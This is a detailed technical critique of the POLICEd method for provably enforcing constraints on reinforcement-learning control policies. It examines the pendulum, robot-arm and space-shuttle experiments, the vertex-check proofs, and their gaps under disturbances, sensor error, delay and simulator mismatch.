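With ε = 0.7, the theorem requires θ̈ ≤ −1.4 radians per second squared at the vertices, so θ̇ must fall by at least 0.028 radians per second in each step that starts at a vertex. It is unclear whether the program enforced this. Bouvier and colleagues say the policy met the repulsion condition, whose formula includes the margin of 2ε, but they then describe that condition as θ̈ ≤ 0. Bouvier's blog post also gives both versions.

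The most natural reading is that the program tested for −1.4 at the vertices, and that the theorem then implies θ̈ ≤ 0 in the rest of the buffer. In their later pendulum experiment, where ε was 0.53, Bouvier and colleagues include the margin explicitly in the condition they train for. This reading could be checked against the training code for the original experiment, but not against the repository published for the later paper, which implements the method for higher relative degrees.

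The difference matters because a policy that only reached θ̈ ≤ 0 at the vertices would have no guarantee. Between the vertices, θ̈ could be as high as 1.4. A pole swinging back at 0.05 radians per second could then stop and start falling outwards again within 0.04 seconds, or two time steps.

Even with the correct threshold, the guarantee applies only to a pole that leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians and is already swinging back. Such a pole keeps swinging back until it leans less than 0.1 radians, provided the cart stays within the buffer's range of positions and speeds. To lean past 0.1 radians again, the pole must move outwards, so it breaks the velocity constraint as it re-enters the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues claim that a trajectory starting with θ̇ < 0 never reaches θ̇ ≥ 0, but this is true only until the pole leaves the buffer. The theorem also does not guarantee that the pole stays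 below 0.2 radians, which is a position limit.

### The robot arm experiment

The second experiment uses a simulated KUKA robot arm with seven joints. Its hand has to reach a fixed target below a box-shaped obstacle without entering the obstacle. The state consists of the seven joint angles and the three coordinates of the hand. Each action changes the joint angles directly, so the hand responds within the same step and its position has relative degree 1. Every episode starts from random joint angles.

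The reward falls with the hand's distance from the target. It includes a bonus for arriving, a penalty for impossible joint angles and a penalty for violating the constraint. Bouvier and colleagues trained their policy with Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), an algorithm in which critics estimate the future reward of each action and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. They compared it with:

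- TD3 with an ordinary network
- Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected total violation
- PPO-Barrier, a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues that learns a barrier function, a function meant to certify which states are safe, along with the policy

They trained the baselines with and without blocking forbidden steps and reported whichever version did better. They ran each trained policy for 500 episodes. The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

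| Method | Episodes without violation | Reached target without violation | Reached target | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd policy | 100% ± 0.0 | 93.4% | 93.4% | −16.22 ± 0.68 |
| CPO | 89.9% ± 2.7 | 2.0% | 2.0% | −96.71 ± 3.45 |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% ± 3.0 | 86.2% | 100% | −41.26 ± 2.30 |
| TD3 | 28.4% ± 3.9 | 12.0% | 75.8% | −45.20 ± 3.23 |
| TD3, trained and evaluated without violation penalty | 69.2% ± 4.1 | – | 100% | −11.07 ± 0.59 |
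| TD3, trained without violation penalty | 53.4% ± 4.4 | 48.8% | 99.8% | −45.69 ± 16.61 |
| POLICEd policy, trained without violation penalty | 41.6% ± 4.3 | 41.6% | 48.0% | −70.09 ± 1.22 |

The POLICEd policy was the only one that never violated the constraint, and it reached the target in 467 of the 500 episodes. PPO-Barrier reached the target in every episode but violated the constraint in 69 of them. The arm can violate the constraint and still reach the target because the simulator blocks a forbidden step and lets the arm continue. On a physical robot, the blocked steps could have been collisions.

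When Bouvier and colleagues removed the violation penalty, the POLICEd policy avoided violations in only 41.6 per cent of episodes, a lower share than an ordinary TD3 network trained the same way. The affine shape makes a policy's behaviour in the buffer easy to check, but it doesn't stop the policy from driving the hand into the obstacle. The policy learns to turn away because training penalises violations.

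For ordinary TD3, the penalty had the opposite effect. TD3 avoided violations in 28.4 per cent of episodes with the penalty and 53.4 per cent without it, and the arm also reached the target less often with the penalty. For TD3, the table contradicts Bouvier and colleagues' claim that leaving out the penalty was vastly detrimental to both kinds of policy. TD3 probably trained badly on the penalised task, which makes it a weak baseline.

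They also write that their policy completes the task without violations more often than any other method "by a 40% margin". In the table, it leads PPO-Barrier by 7.2 percentage points and the next best method, TD3 trained without the penalty, by 44.6 points, so they may have written the sentence before they had the PPO-Barrier result, or left that result out of the comparison.

The POLICEd policy's lead of 7.2 points over PPO-Barrier, measured over 500 episodes, is too large to be an accident of the starting positions. But each row describes one trained policy, and another training run of the same method might do better or worse. Two rows describe TD3 networks trained without the violation penalty, yet one avoided violations in 69.2 per cent of episodes and the other in 53.4 per cent. If they come from separate training runs, that 15.8-point difference between runs is larger than the POLICEd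 policy's lead.

CPO rarely broke the constraint, largely because it rarely got near the target. Bouvier and colleagues found that it became less able to approach the target as training went on, and it often failed to converge even after 20,000 episodes. This may reflect the task or the settings more than the algorithm. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in tests on other tasks, CPO maintained safety during training and recovered from an unsafe start faster than a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight of the violation penalty as it learns.

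The POLICEd policy needed about 150,000 simulated steps to converge, compared with about 250,000 for PPO-Barrier and an average of 4 million for the CPO runs. These counts exclude the extra computing time that POLICE adds to each update.

### Whether the theorem covers the arm

Bouvier and colleagues describe their policy as the only one in the table that is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. The published description does not support this claim for the arm, because the experiment does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

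The theorem concerns a single affine inequality, such as a height limit that applies everywhere. A box has six faces, and the hand is outside the box whenever it is beyond at least one of them. A proof for the upper face alone does not rule out the hand starting above the box, moving sideways past the edge, descending, and entering through a side.

The group's example of a point moving in a unit square has a similar gap. The barrier at height 0.7 and the buffer below it run only from x = 0.4 to x = 1. A point at (0.38, 0.65) is just to the left of the buffer, so the policy doesn't apply its buffer action, and one diagonal step to (0.48, 0.75) crosses the barrier at x = 0.43. Extending the buffer by 0.1 to the left would prevent this crossing.

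A single affine law can, in principle, keep the hand out of a box. If the hand's velocity points away from the box's centre and grows in proportion to the hand's distance from that centre, the hand moves outwards from every face. To prove that a trained policy does this, the designer would have to check a separate inequality for each face. Bouvier and colleagues do not list the inequalities they checked for the arm or report an ε for it.

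The stated sizes also conflict with the text's description of the buffer as surrounding the obstacle on all sides. The obstacle is centred at a height of 0.60 with a side length of 0.06, so it extends from 0.57 to 0.63. The buffer is centred at 0.62 with a size of 0.10, so it extends from 0.57 to 0.67. Their lower faces are therefore at the same height. The target is at a height of 0.50, so a hand moving up from it could enter the obstacle without passing through any buffer.

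This may be a reporting error. MuJoCo, the physics simulator used here, specifies a box by half its side lengths. If the published numbers are half-lengths, the obstacle extends from 0.54 to 0.66 and the buffer from 0.52 to 0.72, so the buffer does surround the obstacle. The buffer would then be 0.02 wide below the obstacle and at the sides, and the discrete theorem would still require that no single step move the hand more than 0.02 towards the obstacle. Bouvier and colleagues say they calculated the sizes from their equations but do not report the hand's largest step.

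### Corners that the arm cannot reach

The vertex check is also difficult in this state space because the joint angles determine where the hand is, so the ten state variables cannot vary independently. For example, if an arm of length 1 has a single joint at angle q above the horizontal, its hand is at height h = sin q. A box with q between 0.3 and 0.5 and h between 0.30 and 0.48 has a corner at q = 0.3 and h = 0.48. The arm can never be in that state, because its hand is at a height of about 0.30 when q = 0.3.

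A box in the arm's ten-dimensional state space has 1,024 corners, each combining one of 128 sets of joint angles with one of 8 hand positions. Each set of joint angles puts the hand in exactly one place, so it can match at most one of the 8. So at least 896 corners are impossible, and probably all of them are, since a match would be a coincidence. The simulator cannot run a step from an impossible state, and Bouvier and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

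The network can still compute an action at such a corner, because it accepts any ten numbers as input. POLICE therefore works as usual, and the designer can check the linear program's condition, ℓ ≤ −ε, at every corner instead of measuring rates. The proof then covers every state the arm can take within the box, provided ε is valid for those states. The designer would have to repeat the calculation for each face of the obstacle.

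This method may be too strict for the arm. The hand's movement depends on the joint changes multiplied by factors that vary with the joint angles, so the same joint change can raise the hand in one posture and lower it in another. An affine function fits such products badly over a wide range of postures, so ε could be too large for any policy to pass. Splitting the buffer into smaller ranges of joint angles would reduce ε, but each piece would need its own affine region and check.

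### What the 500 episodes establish

Without a proof, the only evidence that the arm is safe comes from the 500 test episodes. The table gives the POLICEd policy's success rate as 100 per cent with an interval of ±0.0, but this interval is misleading because the usual formula gives a width of zero whenever every trial succeeds, however few trials there were. A policy that violates the constraint with probability p per episode has a (1 − p)^500 chance of completing 500 independent episodes without a violation. This chance falls to 5 per cent at p ≈ 0.006, so with 95 per cent confidence, the policy violates the constraint in at most about 0.6 per cent of episodes.

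The bound applies to episodes that start from random joint angles, and in many of these the obstacle is not in the way. The TD3 policy trained and evaluated without a violation penalty entered the obstacle in only 30.8 per cent of episodes. If the obstacle mattered in a similar share of the POLICEd policy's episodes, about 154 of the 500 tested whether it could avoid the obstacle. For those starting positions, the same calculation gives a bound of about 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the policy is much safer than the baselines in the table, but testing can provide this kind of evidence for any policy, with or without an affine buffer.

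Bouvier and colleagues presented these results at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024. Their paper on higher relative degrees, released the same month, again compares a POLICEd policy with an ordinary PPO network on the pendulum but does not repeat the arm experiment. No other group appears to have replicated either experiment or made a later comparison, although a limited search could have missed one.

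## Position limits when the controller commands only force

A position limit is harder to enforce when the controller commands only force than when it commands velocity. With velocity commands, the limit has relative degree 1, as Bouvier and colleagues note, and the robot can stop approaching a wall as soon as the policy commands it. The limit has relative degree 2 if the robot accepts only force commands, and the robot keeps moving while it brakes.

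The repulsion condition ẏ ≤ −2ε does not work when the controller commands only force, because ẏ is then part of the state. At a corner of the buffer where the cart moves towards the wall at 1 metre per second, ẏ equals 1 whatever the policy returns, so training cannot make that corner satisfy the condition. Excluding all approaching states from the buffer would remove such corners, but it would also exclude the states that need protection.

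A cart that is too close to the wall to brake in time will hit it, so a guarantee for position limits must include a maximum speed for each distance from the limit.

### A buffer that includes the speed

In their paper on higher relative degrees, which they presented at a control conference in December 2024, Bouvier and colleagues give the buffer a second dimension, the speed of approach ẏ. The buffer still covers positions from d − w to d. At its inner edge it includes speeds up to a chosen maximum v_max, and this maximum shrinks linearly to zero at the limit:

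0 ≤ ẏ ≤ β(d − y), where β = v_max/w

On a graph of speed against position, the buffer is a triangle with corners at (d − w, 0), (d − w, v_max) and (d, 0). Its slanted edge is the speed limit the policy must enforce.

The 1-kilogram cart's rail ends at a wall. With a buffer 0.4 metres wide and a top speed of 1 metre per second, β is 2.5 per second. The cart may move at up to 1 metre per second when it is 0.4 metres from the wall, 0.5 metres per second at 0.2 metres, and 0.1 metres per second at 0.04 metres.

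The speed limit ẏ ≤ β(d − y) has the same form as the condition that permits a slow approach, with β in place of κ. The policy could impose that condition directly, but here it sets only the acceleration ÿ, so it has to keep the speed under a limit that falls as the cart approaches d.

### The condition at the vertices

A state on the slanted edge stays inside the buffer if its speed falls at least as fast as the limit does. The limit β(d − y) changes at the rate −βẏ, so the policy needs ÿ ≤ −βẏ. To allow for the nonlinearity of the system, the method adds the usual margin and requires, at every vertex of the buffer,

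ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ

In this setting ε bounds how far ÿ, rather than ẏ, departs from an affine function over the buffer.

For a relative degree ρ above 2, the policy cannot set ÿ either, so Bouvier and colleagues repeat the step. They differentiate ÿ ≤ −βẏ to get a bound on the third derivative, and continue until they reach the derivative that contains the action. If a vertex v has the coordinates v₁ = y, v₂ = ẏ and so on up to v_ρ, the derivative of order ρ − 1, the condition is

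y^(ρ) ≤ −2ε − βv_ρ at every vertex v of B

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) builds a similar chain of bounds for systems whose equations are known.

The proof for ρ = 2 starts with the corner argument. The term βẏ is affine because it is a multiple of a state variable, and the two steps of the degree-1 proof use up the margin of 2ε as before. Therefore ÿ + βẏ ≤ 0 everywhere in the buffer.

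The quantity g = ẏ + βy has rate of change ÿ + βẏ, so it never rises while the state is in the buffer. If the state enters below the slanted edge, then ẏ < β(d − y), which is the same as g < βd. This inequality continues to hold because g cannot rise, so the state cannot leave through the slanted edge.

The remaining distance d − y can therefore shrink exponentially but never reaches zero, as under the slow-approach condition. A cart that enters the 0.4-metre buffer at just under 1 metre per second is more than 3 centimetres from the wall one second later.

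The same argument gives a sharper bound on the position. While ẏ ≥ 0, βy is at most g, which is at most its value on entry, so

y ≤ y(t₀) + ẏ(t₀)/β

A cart that enters at 0.5 metres per second moves at most 20 centimetres into the buffer. The last line of the published proof has a stray exponential factor, which makes its bound on the speed stronger than the argument supports. The bound without this factor is enough to prove the theorem.

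### How much braking the method demands

At the corner where the state enters at top speed, the condition requires a deceleration of βv_max, or v_max²/w, plus the margin 2ε. Constant braking at v_max²/(2w), half of the first term, would stop the system within the distance w. The method therefore requires at least twice the shortest stopping distance.

For the cart, v_max²/w is 2.5 metres per second squared with a buffer of 0.4 metres, which the 3-newton motor can supply. With a buffer of 0.3 metres it would be 3.3, which is more than the motor can supply, so no policy could pass the vertex check, even though the cart can stop from 1 metre per second in 17 centimetres.

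The excess comes from the straight edge. With constant braking b, the highest speed from which the cart can still stop is √(2b(d − y)), a curve that lies above the straight line between its end points. The method needs a polytope and a condition that is affine in the state, so it excludes the states between the line and the curve. It also makes the cart brake hard at first and then ever more gently, instead of using the motor's full strength throughout.

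If the motor is too weak to meet the condition, the designer can widen the buffer or lower v_max. Lowering v_max is more effective, because halving it reduces the required braking by a factor of four, while doubling the buffer width w reduces the braking only by a factor of two. But the policy outside the buffer must then ensure that the system reaches the buffer more slowly, which the theorem does not cover.

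### The coordinates the method needs

The buffer's sides are limits on y, ẏ and higher derivatives, but a simulator may describe the state by other variables. Bouvier and colleagues therefore assume a map T from the original state to a new one whose first ρ coordinates are y, ẏ, …, y^(ρ−1). T must be invertible so that the designer can set the simulator to the state at each vertex. The policy network must also take the new coordinates as input, because the corner argument requires the policy to be affine in them, and a function that is affine in the old coordinates may not be affine in the new ones.

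For ρ = 2, building T requires knowing how the velocity follows from the state, which depends on geometry, not forces. Bouvier and colleagues call this assumption rather mild, and for ρ = 2 it usually is. For ρ = 3, the new state must include the acceleration. Unless the robot measures its acceleration or the original state contains it, the designer would have to calculate it from the equations of motion, which are assumed to be unknown. Neither of the paper's experiments goes beyond ρ = 2.

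Higher degrees also make the entry condition stricter. With ρ = 3, the state must satisfy ÿ < −βẏ when it enters the buffer, so the system must already be braking. For example, if a cart's controller sets the rate at which the motor's force changes, the theorem does not guarantee safety when the cart coasts into the buffer at constant speed, however slowly it moves.

### Counting the vertices

The sloping sides reduce the number of vertices, because the range of each derivative depends on the value of the one before. For ρ = 2, the speed can range from 0 to v_max at y = d − w but can only be 0 at y = d, so the region has three vertices instead of the four a rectangle would have.

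For ρ = 3, the acceleration ranges from −βv_max to −βẏ. At each of the two corners with ẏ = 0, its extreme values are −βv_max and 0. At the corner with ẏ = v_max, both ends of the range equal −βv_max, so there is only one value. This gives five vertices in total, compared with eight for a box.

Each corner at which a derivative takes its largest value leads to one corner at the next level, and every other corner leads to two. Bouvier and colleagues use this to prove that the number of corners follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. There are 3, 5, 8 and 13 corners for ρ = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Fibonacci count holds when the designer sets the lower bounds of the derivatives as high as the sloping upper bounds allow. Setting them lower covers more states, such as those in which the system brakes harder than βv_max, but can add corners.

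The total number of vertices is this number times the number of corners needed for the remaining state variables, which is 2^(n−ρ) when each has its own range. A system with ten variables and ρ = 2 therefore has 3 × 256 = 768 vertices, compared with 1,024 for a box.

### The pendulum's angle limit

This method can handle the pendulum's actual limit, θ ≤ 0.2 radians. Bouvier and colleagues start the buffer at 0.1 radians and set v_max to 1 radian per second, so β = 1/(0.2 − 0.1) = 10 per second. The permitted angular speed is 2 − 10θ, which falls from 1 to 0 across the buffer. The map T only reorders the four state variables. The buffer is a triangle in the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The cart's position must lie within ±0.9 and its speed within ±1, which forms a rectangle, so the full buffer has 3 × 4 = 12 vertices.

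Fitting an affine function to θ̈ at states sampled from the buffer gave ε = 0.53, so the vertex condition is θ̈ ≤ −1.06 − 10θ̇.

| Angle θ (rad) | Angular speed θ̇ (rad/s) | Required θ̈ (rad/s²) | Vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | at most −1.06 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | at most −11.06 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | at most −1.06 | 4 |

The motor should be strong enough for this. In the group's earlier experiment, an action of magnitude 1 could change θ̇ by about 1 radian per second in a single 0.02-second step, an acceleration of about 50 radians per second squared.

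If the condition holds at all 12 vertices and the cart stays within its ranges, a pole that reaches 0.1 radians at less than 1 radian per second never leans as far as 0.2 radians. The sharper bound limits a pole that arrives at 0.5 radians per second to a lean of 0.1 + 0.5/10 = 0.15 radians.

A run may also start inside the buffer if it starts below the slanted edge. At 0.15 radians the highest permitted outward speed is 0.5 radians per second, so the guarantee covers a pole falling outwards at 0.4 but not one falling at 0.6. The faster pole may still be recoverable.

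Once θ̇ drops below zero, the pole leaves the buffer and swings back towards the vertical. Outside the buffer the policy is unchecked and could let the pole start falling outwards again. But the pole would then re-enter the buffer at zero speed and an angle below 0.2 radians, which is below the slanted edge, so the guarantee would apply again. The experiment that constrained θ̇ instead of θ had no such protection.

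The conditions on the cart are a more serious restriction. To push a leaning pole back, the cart has to accelerate in the direction of the lean, which uses up rail and adds speed. If the cart passes position 0.9 or exceeds a speed of 1 before the pole has stopped, the guarantee ends while the pole is still falling. The theorem assumes this does not happen, but the vertex check does not ensure it. The guarantee also covers only a lean to one side. Bouvier and colleagues leave multiple constraints to future work, but the multi-region method of Ataei and colleagues could supply the affine piece for a second buffer.

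In the simulations, no trajectory of the POLICEd policy that entered the buffer crossed 0.2 radians, while some trajectories of an ordinary network did. Both networks had the same PPO training, which encouraged them to meet the vertex condition. The paper does not report how many trajectories were tested. It also introduces the guarantee with the words "assume that our POLICEd controller" meets the condition, and reports no measured accelerations at the 12 vertices. The result is good evidence that the policy behaves as intended, but readers cannot confirm from the paper that it meets the vertex condition.

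### Time steps

Bouvier and colleagues give the theorem only for continuous time, although the pendulum simulator moves in discrete steps. Inside the buffer, the argument also works for discrete steps. Suppose one step of length δt moves y by ẏδt and lowers ẏ by at least βẏδt. Then βy rises by βẏδt and ẏ falls by at least that much, so their sum g does not rise.

The pole can skip over the inner edge of the buffer in a single time step, so entry needs more care. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a pole moving at 0.9 radians per second can go from just below 0.1 radians to almost 0.118. The permitted speed at that angle is about 0.82 radians per second, so the pole lands in the buffer above the slanted edge, where the guarantee does not apply. A pole that keeps its speed during the step is sure to enter below the edge only if it is slower than about 0.83 radians per second. The designer can restore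 the original limit of 1 radian per second by starting the buffer at a smaller angle with the same β.

### Rechecking ε after training

Because Bouvier and colleagues define ε here for one particular policy, training can change it.

The same motor, whose strength k lies between 1 and 3, can instead set a cart's acceleration, ÿ = ka, in a buffer that includes speeds up to 1 metre per second. Early in training, the policy might return the constant push a = −1, for which ε = 0 as before. The vertex condition requires more braking at higher speeds, so training might produce a = −2.5ẏ. The acceleration is then −2.5kẏ, which contains the product of two state variables, k and ẏ, so the smallest valid ε rises to 1.25.

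With β = 2.5 and the old ε = 0, the new policy passes the vertex check. With the correct ε it fails, because the check then requires a cart at rest to accelerate away from the wall at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the policy returns zero. The policy happens to be safe because k is never below 1, but passing the check with an outdated ε does not prove this.

A designer therefore has to fix the weights, sample the buffer again under the final policy, and repeat the vertex check with the new ε. If the policy fails the check, training has to continue and ε may change again. The paper describes the estimate of 0.53 before it describes training, and doesn't say which policy supplied the actions or whether anyone repeated the estimate after training.

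### Landing the space shuttle

The paper's other experiment is a simplified space shuttle landing. The state consists of the altitude h, the speed v and the flight path angle γ, which is negative in a descent. The policy sets the angle of attack α, the angle between the shuttle's nose and its direction of travel. Let q stand for the air density times v² times the wing area, divided by twice the mass. The dynamics are then

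ḣ = v sin γ

γ̇ = (q·C_L − g cos γ)/v

v̇ = −q·C_D − g sin γ

The lift coefficient is C_L = 2.3 sin²α cos α, and the drag coefficient is C_D = 0.0975 + 0.1819·C_L². Gravity g is 32.174 feet per second squared (misprinted as 32,174 in the paper's list of parameters). The acceleration is not affine in α, and Bouvier and colleagues chose the example partly for that reason, since standard barrier functions cannot handle such a system directly. The system can be made affine by having the controller set the rate at which α changes, but this raises the relative degree.

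Each run starts at 500 feet with a speed of 300 to 400 feet per second and a flight path angle between −30 and −10 degrees, so the initial descent speed is 52 to 200 feet per second. The aim is to be below 50 feet with a descent speed of at most 6 feet per second. Two PPO policies were trained on this task, one ordinary and one POLICEd. The reward penalised abrupt changes in α during the flight and any remaining altitude and vertical speed at the end.

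The constraint is −h ≤ 0, so y = −h and ẏ is the descent speed. The buffer covers the last 50 feet, and v_max is 100 feet per second, so β = 2 per second. The maximum permitted descent speed is therefore 2h, which is 100 feet per second at 50 feet and 20 feet per second at 10 feet.

All the POLICEd trajectories that entered the buffer reached the target conditions, and the shuttle was flying level at touchdown. Under the ordinary policy, α stayed at its limit and the shuttle hit the ground at more than 6 feet per second, which counts as a crash.

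### What the shuttle's buffer can prove

Taken literally, the constraint −h ≤ 0 forbids the shuttle to reach the ground. If the buffer extended down to zero speed, the theorem would prove that the shuttle never lands, because its altitude would shrink exponentially without reaching zero. Bouvier and colleagues avoid this by setting the buffer's lower bound at a descent speed of 6 feet per second. Their appendix requires the lower bound to be zero or less, so that it never exceeds the sloping upper bound. But with a lower bound of 6, the two bounds meet at an altitude of 3 feet, where 2h = 6, and the buffer ends there.

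If the vertex condition holds, a shuttle that enters below the slanted edge can't be sinking faster than 6 feet per second when it passes a height of 3 feet. The theorem does not apply below that height. Lift and drag can only slow a descent in this model, so the worst case is free fall from there, with the shuttle landing at √(6² + 2 × 32.174 × 3), or about 15 feet per second. The guarantee would therefore rule out a violent crash but still allow a touchdown at more than twice the intended speed.

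However, the vertex condition probably cannot hold. The coordinates are h, ḣ and γ, which give the speed as v = ḣ/sin γ. This formula is undefined in level flight, where sin γ is zero. The cut-off at 6 feet per second excludes level flight from the buffer, but corners that combine a slow descent with a steep path are still a problem.

Take a shuttle that flies at 350 feet per second and sinks at 50, so its flight path angle is about −8.2 degrees. A buffer that covers this state must have corners at that angle or a steeper one, and some of them have a descent speed of 6 feet per second. Sinking so slowly on such a steep path means flying at 42 feet per second or less. From the equations above, the vertical acceleration is

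ḧ = −g + q(C_L cos γ − C_D sin γ)

At 42 feet per second, lift and drag contribute at most about 2 feet per second squared of acceleration, while gravity contributes 32 downward. The vertex condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 2 × 6 + 2ε, or 12 plus the margin. No angle of attack can provide this, so no policy can pass the check on a buffer that includes this ordinary approach.

Bouvier and colleagues do not report the buffer's range of γ or an ε for the shuttle, and they do not say that they ran the vertex check. The soft landings therefore show that the POLICEd policy learned the task better than its one baseline, but the simulated trajectories are the only evidence that it enforces the theorem's buffer.

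Replacing γ with the speed v as the third coordinate would remove the impossible corners, because every corner would then describe a normal flying speed and the angle would follow from sin γ = ḣ/v. The entry speed would still be too high. At a descent of 100 feet per second, the condition requires an upward acceleration of 200 feet per second squared, but a shuttle flying at 300 feet per second can reach only about 69. Setting v_max = 40 lowers β to 0.8 and the required acceleration to 32, which allows an ε of up to about 18 at that speed. The buffer would then end at 7.5 feet instead of 3, because a gentler slope reaches 6 feet per second at a greater height. A shuttle in free fall from there would touch down at up to 23 feet per second.

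## What the vertex check leaves unproved for nonlinear systems

The shuttle's guarantee covers only its buffer, and every guarantee from a vertex check has limits of this kind. The algebra proves only that the output y of the modelled system does not rise anywhere in the buffer if ε is valid and the policy meets the repulsion condition at the corners. To conclude that a real machine stays within its limit, the designer also has to assume that the state remains in the modelled range S, that the machine moves as the simulator does, and that the policy receives the true state and acts on it at once. The designer must also trust ε, which can be too low if it is estimated from samples alone.

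### Trajectories that leave the modelled states

So far, p has been constant in the system ẏ = 2p(1 − p) + a. Suppose instead that p rises by 0.1 per second and that the buffer covers only values of p from 0 to 0.5. Then ε is 0.0625, so y has to fall by at least 0.125 per second at the corners. The affine policy a = −0.125 − p achieves this if the motor is strong enough, and ẏ becomes −2(p − 0.25)², which is never positive. A run that enters the buffer at p = 0.4 is protected for one second. After that, p exceeds 0.5 and the network may return any action.

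For a short task, the designer can extend S by the distance p can travel before the task ends. For a longer task, the policy would also have to keep the state inside S. Habets and van Schuppen's theorem on keeping an affine system inside a polytope gives inequalities for every face of the polytope, and a single affine policy has to satisfy them all.

No policy can catch the pole from every corner of the pendulum's buffer while keeping the system inside it. To catch a pole that leans to the right, the cart has to accelerate to the right. At the corners where the cart already moves right at the buffer's top speed, any such acceleration takes it out of the buffer. The designer would need a differently shaped region that permits high cart speeds only when the pole hardly leans. In their work on higher relative degrees, Bouvier and colleagues advise the designer to set the side limits wide enough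 to include every trajectory that needs protection, rather than asking the policy to enforce them.

### A buffer in front of part of a wall

A state can also get around a buffer that covers only part of a boundary. In the unit-square example of Bouvier and colleagues, the obstacle is a line at height 0.7 from horizontal position s₁ = 0.4 to s₁ = 1, and the buffer under it starts at height 0.6. A point moves towards a target above the obstacle, by up to 0.1 per step in each direction.

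From (0.39, 0.65), just outside the buffer, the action (1, 1) takes the point across the line at s₁ = 0.44. The certificate does not rule this out, because it places no condition on actions outside the buffer. A trained network is continuous, so it is unlikely to change from no upward push at s₁ = 0.4 to a full upward push at 0.39. But further out, a more gradual change is enough to cross the line, as when the action (1, 0.7) takes the point from (0.33, 0.65) to (0.43, 0.72).

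The discrete-time proof shows that a state which crosses the limit at the next time step must have a height between 0.6 and 0.7, but it breaks down when it concludes that the state is in the buffer. This conclusion follows only if the buffer contains every state in S at those heights, as the theorem's third hypothesis requires.

Starting the buffer at s₁ = 0.3 closes the gap. A step that crosses the line does so at s₁ = 0.4 or beyond and moves at most 0.1 to the right, so it must begin at 0.3 or beyond. A smaller extension would not cover every available action, since the action (1, 0.5) takes the point from (0.31, 0.65) to (0.41, 0.70), which is on the line. But the point must pass to the left of the line to reach its target, and it cannot rise through the added strip, so the extension narrows the opening from 0.4 to 0.3.

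By the same reasoning, the buffer for other obstacles should extend sideways by the greatest distance the state can move sideways in one step. In continuous time, the original buffer would be enough except for a path that runs exactly into the end of the line, because any other path to the line from the left has to enter the buffer through its side and cannot rise after that.

The point could also cross the line from above. Bouvier and colleagues argue that a policy trained to reach the target won't do this, because crossing would move the point away from the target. That is reasonable to expect from training, but the vertex check does not prove it.

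### Disturbances and noise

Wind or friction can change the rate at which the output approaches its limit. Suppose that

ẏ = Cf(s, a) + u(t)

where the disturbance u can take any value between −δ and δ. If the designer tests the corners in an undisturbed simulator, the repulsion condition becomes

Cf(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε − δ at every vertex v of B

The proof is the same as before, with an extra −δ on each line. The value of ℓ is at most −ε − δ at the corners and therefore throughout the buffer. The undisturbed rate is then at most −δ, and the disturbed rate is at most zero.

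On a real machine, the disturbance also acts during the test. It can make y fall faster by δ at the moment of measurement, which makes a corner look safer than it is. The measured rates must therefore be at most −2ε − 2δ.

In the example with constant p and ε = 0.25, a simulator test now requires a ≤ −0.5 − δ. With actions limited to ±0.6, the policy can withstand a disturbance of at most 0.1. In discrete time, the largest upward step also grows by δ times the length of the time step, and the buffer must be at least as wide as this upward step.

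A disturbance that acts only on other state variables needs no extra margin, because the bound on ẏ holds at every state in the buffer. But the disturbance may push the state out of S.

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no δ is valid for it. If the designer sets δ to four standard deviations, upward noise exceeds it in about one step in 32,000. If the noise is independent at each step, the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 steps is about 3 per cent. The chance that y crosses the constraint is lower, since one such step only lets y rise briefly, but the constraint is no longer guaranteed to hold. Bouvier and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics without model error, and expect that robust control methods can extend their approach to uncertain systems.

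### Sensor errors and delay

If a sensor reading differs from the true state by Δ, an affine policy Ds + e returns an action that is off by DΔ. This changes ℓ by NDΔ, where N is the action's coefficient in ℓ, so the corner rates need an extra margin equal to the largest possible size of NDΔ. For the policy a = 2 − 2.5y, which lets the state approach the limit slowly, a sensor error of 0.01 in y requires a margin of 0.025, while a policy that applies a constant push requires no extra margin.

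The sensor reading can also be outside the buffer while the true state is inside it, so the designer has to make the network affine on a region that extends beyond the buffer by the largest sensor error on every side.

Delay has its worst effect when the state enters the buffer, because the motor is still carrying out a command issued before the state entered. With p constant and actions limited to ±0.6, y can rise at up to 1.1 per second. If commands take 0.1 seconds to reach the motor, y can rise from 0.8 to 0.91 before the buffer's push of −0.5 takes effect and stops it from rising further within the buffer. In continuous time, a buffer of width 0.2 is wide enough for a delay of up to about 0.18 seconds. If the action varies across the buffer, the delay also acts like a sensor error, with Δ equal to the distance the state travels during the delay.

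### When the machine differs from the simulator

If the machine's rate ẏ never exceeds the simulator's by more than δ, the margin for a disturbance covers the difference. Finding δ is hard because it requires running the machine close to the limit before anyone knows that the policy is safe there.

Small errors can use up a motor's reserve. Suppose the real motor delivers 80 per cent of the commanded action. A command of −0.5, which was just enough in the simulator, then produces a push of only −0.4, and at p = 0.5 the output rises at 0.1 per second. A push of −0.5 would require a command of −0.625, but the motor accepts commands only down to −0.6, so the real system has no safe policy even though the simulated one does.

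A slow motor causes a more basic problem because its force takes time to build up, whereas simulators often apply a commanded force at once. The force is then part of the state, and the command only sets how fast the force changes. A speed limit that had relative degree 1 now has relative degree 2. At a corner where the motor is still pushing outwards, no command can make y fall immediately, so no margin δ smaller than the motor's full effect is valid. If the lag is short, the designer can widen the buffer as for a delay. Otherwise, the designer has to use the method for higher relative degrees, with the motor's force as a state variable.

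How often a controller updates its output can change whether it meets a safety requirement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between programs that verify neural network controllers. In one test, a network updates a pendulum's torque every 0.05 seconds, and the angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three programs proved that it does. The fourth program, which can only model a network that updates its output continuously, found a starting state from which the same network, updating continuously, does not bring the pendulum into the range in time.

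### Curvature and the size of the buffer

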